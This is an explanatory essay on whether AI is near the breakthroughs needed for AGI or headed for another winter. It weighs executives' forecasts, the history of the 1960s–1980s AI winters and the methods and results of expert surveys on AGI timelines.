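# Is AI Close to Its Last Breakthroughs or to Another Winter? The Argument from Momentum and the Evidence on Remaining Gaps

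## The two claims and the terms they rest on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds a capable human across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Some researchers think AGI is one or two conceptual breakthroughs away. Others expect a long stall, citing two earlier collapses of the field, abilities that present systems lack, and inputs such as chips, electricity and data that cannot grow indefinitely at the present pace.

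The best-known advocate of the "one or two" claim is Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. In December 2025, Business Insider reported him saying that scaling (more computing power and data with broadly the same method) might be enough to produce AGI, but that he suspected "one or two" other breakthroughs would also be needed. He repeated the number in January 2026 to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, and put AGI five to ten years away. By October his estimate was two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has an interest in the answer, as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and as head of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery firm that raised 2.1 billion dollars this year, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA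 com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, went further on 3 September 2026, when he told reporters at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, records that he left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI. Asked whether his statement was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use without consequence.

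The denial came from Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. Elon Musk had said that an announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, marked the arrival of superintelligence. On 22 November LeCun replied, in a post reprinted by NDTV (2026), that this was a strange kind of superintelligence if it still could not drive a car as a teenager can. Strictly, he was denying superintelligence and not AGI, but an ability that most 17-year-olds have bears on both. He too has something at stake, as he has long opposed the view that large language models lead to human-level AI.

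### A date that moved out and then in

Hassabis's estimate did not shorten steadily. The years in the right-hand column come from adding his range to the date on which he spoke.

| When he spoke | His estimate | Years it implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
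| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The January 2025 figure comes from Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, the February one from Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), and the May one from Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry's forecasts, published the May and January statements together and agreed with the slower one. The latest window falls inside the one Hassabis gave 21 months earlier. The 2026 figures alone look like rapid convergence, but all five together fluctuate around the end of the decade.

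The gaps he named changed much less than the dates. In January 2025 he listed reasoning, planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses. In April 2026, according to Tom's Guide, he listed learning from experience, memory, reasoning and consistency. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. It adds that he has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, objects that a date a few years away is hard to reconcile with a list of research breakthroughs that nobody has yet made.

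### How a present system is made

A system such as GPT-6 Astra begins as a large language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Pretraining sets the program's parameters, an enormous number of adjustable values. Developers run the program over a vast body of text and, at each position, compute a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. Measured in bits, the penalty is 1 if *p* was one half and about 6.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure then shifts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and the cycle repeats.

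Predicting text well takes knowledge as well as grammar. For example, reliably completing "the capital of Peru is" requires some geography. Training a model to do this also takes a lot of hardware. OpenAI said that Astra's training run, its largest so far, used more than 100,000 graphics processors.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the developers adjust its parameters so that the kinds of attempt that succeeded become more probable. Models trained at length in this way write out intermediate steps before they answer, and are called reasoning models. The technique works best where answers are easy to check. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis said on a Davos panel in January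 2026 that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because people can verify the output, whereas checking a prediction about a chemical compound may require a laboratory experiment.

Developers then surround the model with software, called a harness, that feeds it information, keeps its notes and lets it act. The harness passes the model's output to tools (a browser, a code interpreter, a spreadsheet) and returns the results as new text, which the model uses to produce its next step. A system that works in this loop is an agent. The harness can greatly affect a model's performance. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. The same model scored 62.7 per cent under the standard test and 99.9 per cent in a setup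 that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

The parameters normally stay fixed after release, or "frozen", as Hassabis put it in Observer. Anything an agent finds out while working is kept only in its notes or in its context window, the text that the model can take in at one time.

### Two definitions, one system

By one definition, AGI arrived years ago. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The early large language models were clumsy, but people could ask them to do almost anything, including things nobody had directly trained them to do. If generality is the criterion, Astra is AGI, and so were its much weaker predecessors of 2023.

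By Hassabis's definition, however, Astra is not AGI. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, as well as the physical skills of athletes. In October, a month and a half after Astra's launch, he still put AGI two or three years away. It is unclear whether his definition stayed the same as his predicted date moved closer. Accounts of the October interview mention cognition but not robotics. If he no longer requires physical skills, his forecast shortened partly because the goal became easier.

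OpenAI's charter sets a third standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard reported Astra's results alongside this standard. The model scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating workflows of several steps. The last score is hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at "most" work, but it is weak evidence without a human score for comparison. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI a very poorly defined term.

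Matching a capable human across all cognitive tasks is a looser standard than Hassabis's, since a capable human need not be Einstein, but a stricter one than Agüera y Arcas's, since a capable human learns a new job by doing it.

### Three sizes of advance

"Breakthrough" is as elastic a word as AGI, and a count of breakthroughs means little until their size is fixed. Three sizes are useful.

- Business-as-usual research is incremental improvement by known methods, for example a larger training run on better-filtered data. Hassabis had this in mind when he told Kantrowitz that there was still plenty of headroom in existing techniques.
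- A standard breakthrough is a new method on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, which made reinforcement learning on checkable problems a major source of progress.
- A paradigm shift reshapes the field. The example is the pretrained transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 combined with pretraining on very large bodies of text. Today's language models descend from it.

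Hassabis did not say how big a breakthrough he meant. He spoke of "really big, insightful innovations", which is more than routine progress, and in the same answer he mentioned work on new architectures of the kind that had produced the transformer. Predicting two more advances like reasoning models is very different from predicting two more like the transformer. He was also counting methods rather than gaps. The abilities he listed in January 2026 (continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window, long-term planning) outnumber his breakthroughs, so he must expect either that one new method would close several gaps or that ordinary research will close some of them.

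### Winter and plateau

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply, as in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. A plateau is a long halt or marked slowing in what AI systems can do. AI could go through a winter, a plateau, both or neither.

| | Capability keeps rising | Capability stalls |
|---|---|---|
| **Money and interest hold** | Continued advance, which may or may not reach AGI soon | A plateau without a winter: firms go on spending and sell what already works |
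| **Money and interest collapse** | A winter without a plateau: companies fail while researchers go on improving systems with less | A plateau and a winter together |

"Last breakthroughs or another winter" covers only two corners of this table, and the top left corner is wider than the phrase suggests. Systems could improve every year for two decades and still lack some ability that every adult has. Hassabis separates money from capability. In an interview after Google released Gemini 3, he called some of the current financing "a little unsustainable" and said that Google would do well whether or not the bubble burst, but he kept his estimate for AGI, The Decoder reported. Money and capability do affect each other, though. Frontier training runs are expensive, so a collapse in funding would slow them, and investors tend to leave if they see no improvement for some years.

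### The two arguments

The case that AI is close to its last breakthroughs is usually an argument from momentum. Brockman gave Kantrowitz a short version in April 2026, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that the debate about how far text models could go was over, that they would go to AGI, and that much better models were already in sight. At Davos, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, described a mechanism by which models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next generation of models, which shortens each cycle. He granted that chip manufacture and training time are hard to speed up this way, but found it very hard to see how the process could take longer than a few years. Written out, the argument runs as follows.

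1. The abilities of AI systems have grown fast for several years and are still growing.
2. Obstacles that experts once thought fundamental have fallen to scaling or to methods that researchers found within a few years.
3. The inputs behind this progress will keep growing, or AI's own contribution to AI research will make up the difference.
4. The gaps that remain are of the same kind as the obstacles that fell.
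5. Therefore the remaining gaps will close soon, and AGI is a few years away.

Benchmark scores and time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete, in skilled-human working time) can show whether abilities are growing and how fast. The record of past forecasts shows which obstacles experts considered fundamental and what happened to them. The evidence on inputs is spending, chip supply, electricity and data, along with measurements of how much research AI systems do themselves. Hassabis was more careful than Amodei about that last measure. In May 2026 he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he saw only "soft self-improvement", meaning coding agents that make engineers more productive. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the remaining obstacles resemble those already overcome. A trend line cannot support this assumption, because a benchmark measures only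 the abilities that its tasks require. The relevant evidence comes from inventories of missing abilities and from experiments designed to expose a single one.

The opposing argument also reasons from the past, over a longer stretch of it.

1. Forecasts of imminent human-level AI have failed since the 1950s, and two booms have ended in winters.
2. Present systems lack abilities that capable humans have, and years of scaling have not supplied them.
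3. No known method supplies them, and nobody can schedule a discovery.
4. The inputs that carried recent progress cannot keep growing at their recent rate.
5. Therefore AI will probably stall for a long time short of AGI.

History and the accuracy of past forecasts both bear on the opening premise, but two winters are a small sample, and a forecast that misses its date can still be right about the direction. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code by September, which did not come true even at Anthropic. The following January, Amodei told an audience at Davos that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. That anecdote comes from an interested party, but it suggests the forecast was early more than wrong.

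Experiments can test whether the abilities are really missing, since a weakness that disappears with a better harness was never a gap in the model. The premise about discovery is the hardest to test. The evidence for it is how quickly earlier breakthroughs arrived and the state of research on the leading candidates, especially continual learning. Figures on chips, power, data and investment help show how long the inputs can grow. They are also relevant to the pace of discovery, because the same spending pays for the search for new methods, so a fall in spending would slow that search.

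## The history of AI winters

Before each of the two AI winters, researchers attracted funding with an argument from momentum. They had programs that worked, and they inferred from what those programs did that the remaining capabilities would follow. The inference was wrong both times.

### Machine translation

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated simple, selected Russian sentences into clean English, such as "TNT is produced from coal". American defence, intelligence and science agencies funded research on machine translation for the next decade. In 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that the agencies had spent about 19.8 million dollars by 1965.

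ALPAC printed four current systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Air Force's system produced "cages of different fabrics" for cells of different tissues, and it listed "onion/bow" among the plants because one Russian word means both. A descendant of Georgetown's program translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Human translators settle such cases by knowing what biologists write about, but the programs had only dictionaries and grammar rules. The sentences translated in 1954 had not required such knowledge. ALPAC judged the ten-year-old samples more readable than the new ones.

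In one test, people reading unedited machine translations in physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations and scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension. When the Georgetown project corrected its machine output by hand in 1962, after eight years of work, the process took slightly longer and cost more than human translation. The committee also found no shortage of human translators.

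Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, had already written in 1964 that the work had come up against a "semantic barrier", and that adequate translation would have to wait for machines that could "understand" the text. He told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the necessary knowledge.

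ALPAC wanted computer research on language to continue, and its chairman estimated that it needed $2.5 to 3 million a year. But Hutchins (1996) points out that most of the funded research was then on full-scale machine translation, so the committee's verdict against translation affected nearly all of the field. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Earlier cuts also contributed to the decline. Air Force support, the largest single source of money, had already dropped from $2.05 million in 1964 to $0.68 million in 1965.

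### Perceptrons, search and the Lighthill report

Neural networks ran into a mathematical obstacle. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed with money from the US Navy, multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. It can learn many distinctions from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that it cannot compute some very simple ones. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*, this requires:

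- *t* ≥ 0, so that two zeros give 0;
- *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*, so that either input alone gives 1;
- *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*, so that both together give 0.

Adding *w*₁ > *t* to *w*₂ > *t* gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the sum must exceed *t*, which contradicts the requirement for both inputs together. No choice of weights works, so training cannot find one.

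A second layer of units removes the perceptron's limit, but researchers at the time had no good way to train one. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, writes that the field largely abandoned perceptrons after the proof. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that a leading 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, on the ground that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded. Neural networks recovered with the deep learning systems of the 2010s, about four decades after the proof.

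Most AI researchers preferred programs that manipulated symbols according to rules of logic. To prove a theorem or plan a task, such a program searches through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. If every step offers ten choices, there are 10⁵ possible five-step sequences and 10¹⁰ possible ten-step sequences. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

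Researchers responded by working on smaller problems. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971) answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. It could work out, for instance, whether any object was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing it rested on. Students read extracts from its dialogue for decades. According to Haigh, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even within its simulated world.

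In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill (1972) identified this "combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of the field's disappointments. He divided the research into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them, which meant building robots and general problem-solvers. He thought that automation and brain modelling had produced respectable results, but that the bridge, where the field's general ambitions lay, was failing. Programs succeeded only when their programmers supplied extensive, detailed knowledge about one narrow domain. The best chess programs played like good club amateurs, and even then they relied on a formula for judging positions that people had constructed from their own skill.

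Lighthill was a layman who had spent two months on the subject. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, observed in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. McCarthy had an obvious interest in the matter, but his criticism of Lighthill's method is fair. It does not answer Lighthill's point about the combinatorial explosion, which, according to Lighthill, specialists in theorem-proving were themselves emphasising by then. Lighthill's predictions had mixed success. He reported a general view that nobody would build a general learning system with a large knowledge base in the twentieth century, and nobody did. He also thought that machine recognition of handwriting appeared completely out of reach, but banks had machines reading handwritten cheques before the century ended.

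### How cold the 1970s were

In an earlier *Communications of the ACM* column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh disputes the usual story that Lighthill's survey ended British support for AI and that American funders followed. He writes that the Science Research Council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, then the most important in Britain. The Council published the survey in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), with replies from four researchers, including Michie. Haigh finds it unclear whether an attack on one controversial laboratory caused any cuts abroad.

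American funding tightened for a separate reason. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. It had not required competitive review or specific results, but now it attached conditions to its funding.

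Haigh gives no figure for the cuts, but he does give membership figures for the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society. The group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst. By then it included one in eleven of the society's members. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in English-language books also rose steadily through the decade. Haigh suspects that the story of a winter comes from the few elite laboratories that did lose money, since their researchers gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs.

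Membership figures measure interest, not grants, so they cannot show that nobody lost funding. But a winter as defined here requires both funding and interest to fall sharply, and interest rose in the 1970s. Senator keeps the traditional dating of the winter, from the mid-1970s to 1980. Even on his account, the field recovered in only about half a decade, through a different method.

### Expert systems

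Lighthill's best example of success was DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. It worked because its developers had built in a great deal of chemistry. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had led the project, concluded that if programs succeed only when they contain detailed knowledge, the job is to collect that knowledge.

The resulting programs, called expert systems, keep knowledge separate from reasoning. The knowledge is a list of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A general program, the inference engine, applies the rules that fit the facts of a case, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it reaches an answer. It can also work backwards from a possible answer to the facts that would support it. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed human experts, wrote rules, ran them on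 test cases and traced each mistake to the rule behind it. Feigenbaum maintained that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), gave expert systems commercial credibility. It turned customers' orders for minicomputers into complete and workable configurations, and its initial release had 480 rules. XCON cut months from delivery times, and DEC claimed that it and a related system saved more than 40 million dollars a year.

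Senator cites estimates that about 1 billion dollars was invested in expert systems in 1985. Start-ups sold companies empty rule engines, called shells, to fill with their own rules. MIT alone produced two firms selling Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the programming language of most AI research.

Governments also funded AI. Japan had announced a Fifth Generation project to build computers that people could address in ordinary language, and Feigenbaum successfully campaigned in the United States to present it as an economic threat. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative to put expert systems, vision and language understanding into military equipment, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. Haigh writes that the initiative's planners assumed existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved.

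### The warning of 1984

The phrase "AI winter" reached a wide audience while the boom was still growing. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing a worst case five years ahead. DARPA's vehicles would not drive, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, the start-ups would fail, the large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to get money. He did not think this scenario, or even a milder version, very likely.

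His fellow panellists disagreed about the danger. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures, but also enough successes to sustain interest, and thought government funding would probably grow. John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would turn away and thought they would become better informed. An audience member asked which expert systems had succeeded since XCON. McDermott named several, but admitted that he did not know how much the companies were using them or how much money they saved.

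Roger Schank, also of Yale, predicted how commercial disappointment would lead to an AI winter. Large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to senior officials in Washington.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University came closest to identifying the technical obstacle. He complained that people saw a few systems working, concluded that "all it takes is more of the same", and so planned to run 30,000 rules or 50,000 frames (a frame is a structured description of a type of object or event). He thought the hard part was analysing what experts know and how they use it, which larger or faster systems would not do. People had therefore described both the obstacle and the route to the bust years in advance, but others with equally good credentials had given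 confident reassurances, and an investor in 1984 had no easy way of telling who was right.

### The collapse

Most of McDermott's worst case came true. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, although its work on speech recognition had gone well. Lisp machines lost their market to general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers and could improve faster. Popular histories date the fall of the Lisp machine market to 1987. Contrary to the scenario, Japan continued the Fifth Generation project into the early 1990s, but it never became the threat Feigenbaum had described.

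Expert systems failed to spread for reasons that XCON's success had hidden. They were brittle, giving unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered. They could not learn, so people had to revise the rules whenever the world changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. By DEC's own estimate, the savings easily justified the expense, but few companies had a problem so well suited to rules or could hire so many scarce specialists. Empty shells sold badly because most of the cost was in acquiring the knowledge. Senator adds that many systems automated only a small part of a professional's work. Even a perfect diagnostic program would have saved doctors little time, since diagnosis is a small part of their job.

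Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to escape brittleness. Its leader, Doug Lenat, proposed to write down enough everyday knowledge for the program to learn the rest by reading, and estimated that this would take 2,000 years of human labour. According to Haigh, an industrial consortium gave him 400 researchers and more than 500 million dollars. Cyc now holds about 30 million rules, but it never gained the general reading ability Lenat hoped for, partly because writing a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible.

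James Hendler, a computer scientist, offered a different explanation in 2008, which Wilson (2025) sets out in *NLP Meets the World*. Hendler traced the winter of the 1980s to three conditions that came together:

- The US government had cut AI research funding in the 1970s. The effect arrived five to ten years late, because projects with money already approved ran their course.
- AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which industry was using successfully, in favour of topics where they had made less progress. The field therefore got little credit for what worked.
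- The hardware needed for AI became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the existing balance of power within research.

The hardware condition fits the fate of the Lisp machines. The disowning has some support, since database companies such as Oracle later absorbed rule processing into their products, where few people thought of it as AI. The delayed cuts are harder to match with the dates, because the delay would have ended around 1980, when private money was arriving, and DARPA's large programme followed in 1983. Schank's remarks in 1984 suggest a way to reconcile the two. He said a DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on, a shortage that a decade of thin funding for training might produce. Wilson considers the three conditions too subjective to say firmly whether they hold today.

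Estimates of how long AI took to recover depend on the measure. Senator dates the end of the winter to the mid-1990s. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump, noting that by 2010 references to AI in books were at less than a third of their 1980s peak and that no Turing Award, computing's highest honour, went to AI between 1995 and 2010. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) describes a panel that May at which founders of the field, including Minsky, were still deploring decades without progress. The breakthrough in computer vision that began the present boom came the following year.

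### From expert systems to language models

Senator presented his paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the successor to the conference where McDermott gave his warning. He treats language models as another way of capturing knowledge and compares the two booms.

| | Expert systems | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge comes from | Rules written by hand after interviews with experts | Text on the internet, absorbed in training |
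| Papers with the term in their title at AAAI conferences | 8 in 1980 | 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024, 264 in 2025 |
| Investment in one year | About 1 billion dollars (1985) | Over 252 billion dollars (2024, all corporate AI) |
| Special hardware | Workstations in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories | Chips from some of the world's richest companies, built into ordinary computing |

The investment figures measure slightly different things, but no adjustment for inflation or scope would come near closing a gap that large. Senator also quotes one survey finding that 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one function, but another that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing.

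Senator distinguishes three ways for a boom to end. In disillusionment, which is what happened to expert systems, unmet expectations dry up funding even for what works. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly and the technology becomes one component among others. In an "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet eventually did. He thinks, and hopes, that slow deflation is by far the most likely outcome for language models, but he does not rule out that scaling will lead to AGI.

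His comparison is useful on money and reputation but weak on capability, because he deliberately leaves aside whether language models can reason or will reach AGI. The bust of the 1980s came largely from what the systems could not do, so whether it will recur depends on that question. He also wrote in 2025, a year before GPT-6 Astra, when the recent release of GPT-5 had made claims about scaling look less convincing.

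The most important difference in his table is the source of the knowledge. Expert systems stopped spreading because each new domain needed new interviews, rules and staff. A language model learns law, chemistry and cookery in the same training run, and a better model is usually better at all of them. The bottleneck that ended the 1980s boom therefore does not apply in its old form. Two of the old complaints still apply, because language models make errors that are hard to predict and, being frozen after release, do not learn on the job.

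### How much two cases can show

Even if only three in ten AI booms ended in a bust, two booms in a row would both do so about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If Haigh is right about the 1970s, there is only one case to go on. He adds that even the 1980s winter may have been limited to the United States and Britain, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

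Research continued after the funding fell. Neural network researchers worked under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", because "AI" had come to mean symbolic programs. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and statistical methods spread through search engines and fraud detection. The 1990s were a winter in funding, but performance on individual tasks did not plateau. Progress toward general ability, which AGI requires, came much closer to a plateau, since none of these systems could do anything outside its own task.

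Commercially, today's AI boom is even less like the two before it. Neither had anything like the revenue or the number of users that AI companies have now, and XCON, the showpiece of the 1980s, was worth 40 million dollars a year. Large revenue makes a sudden loss of all funding less likely, but it does not make the remaining research problems easier.

Machines now routinely translate scientific articles, so researchers did overcome Yngve's semantic barrier, as he expected. Doing so took roughly half a century and relied on neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text, not on better versions of the grammars and dictionaries of the 1960s. Both present-day arguments can draw on this record. It gives little support to the idea that a named obstacle is permanent, and just as little to the idea that the method that exposed an obstacle will be the one to remove it, or that the obstacle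 will be removed within a funding cycle.

History most firmly supports the conclusion that a method can succeed on selected problems and fail to extend to others. The researchers often could not see the selection. The sentences in the 1954 translation demonstration avoided ambiguity, Winograd's blocks world left out nearly everything in the real one, and DEC's order forms happened to suit rules. The limits became plain when somebody tried the method on material its builders had not chosen, such as an ordinary article on space biology. Unlike the earlier systems, language models have already passed many tests of that sort. But their recent gains owe much to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which are also a selected set. If the old pattern repeats, it will show up in work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

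## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

A survey puts the kind of question that divided the 1984 panel to hundreds or thousands of researchers, which reduces the influence of any one person's enthusiasm or self-interest but does not make the question easier to answer.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The organisers paid participants, and the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting mainly people worried about the dangers. Grace, who leads the series, reports in *FAQ*, an account of the method, that 2,778 people responded, or 15 per cent. She adds that, based on one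 analysis of 199 surveys, the expected response to a mailing of that size would be about 10 per cent.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 survey invitations in December 2024, received 2,052 replies (about 10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its mailing list.

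The central question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a stricter standard than AGI because machines must outperform people at everything and cost less. Respondents should consider feasibility, not adoption, ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

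*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how the analysts turn the answers into one date. Half the respondents receive three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and estimate how many years it will take for the event to reach each one. The other half receive three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability that the event will have happened by each. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, because this two-parameter curve starts at zero and can have a long tail, which suits waiting times. The analysts then average all the curves, and the published date is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

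That date may not match any respondent's opinion. If half the respondents were sure of 2030 and half were sure of 2100, the average curve would stay at exactly 50 per cent between those years, and one person's change of mind could move the published date by seventy years. Real answers are spread more smoothly, but Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

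| Survey round | 50% year, machines better at every task | 50% year, every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The change from round to round is more informative than any single date, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical. The forecast date for every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) warns that an average can also shift because different people answered. AI Impacts had expanded its list of venues from two to six, but respondents from the added venues held much the same views as the others, so most of the movement was probably a real change of mind. Researchers sensibly revised their forecasts after seeing new systems,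 but this means their earlier answers had not anticipated those systems.

### One event, two dates

The right-hand column of the table comes from a question about nearly the same event. AI Impacts asked a separate group, 774 people in 2023, when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines beat people at every task, nearly every occupation should be automatable too. Yet the forecast dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024.

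Grace and colleagues do not know why. One difference is that the people who answered about occupations had first estimated when four jobs would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and had thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may notice more of what machines lack than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. This is a guess, but if it is right, it favours the later dates.

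Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, respondents given fixed probabilities and asked for years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while for those given fixed years and asked for probabilities the figure was 34 years. The gap between the answers to these equivalent questions was larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

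Readers can also misunderstand the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, states that the date for occupations is about economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." (Language models drafted most of the review, and people checked it.) The review is more useful on the general weakness of the field. There are no resolved forecasts of AGI to check anyone's judgement against, and people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they agree on definitions.

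### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave of April and May 2026. The paper gives no response rate, but 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both this wave and the first, in 2025.

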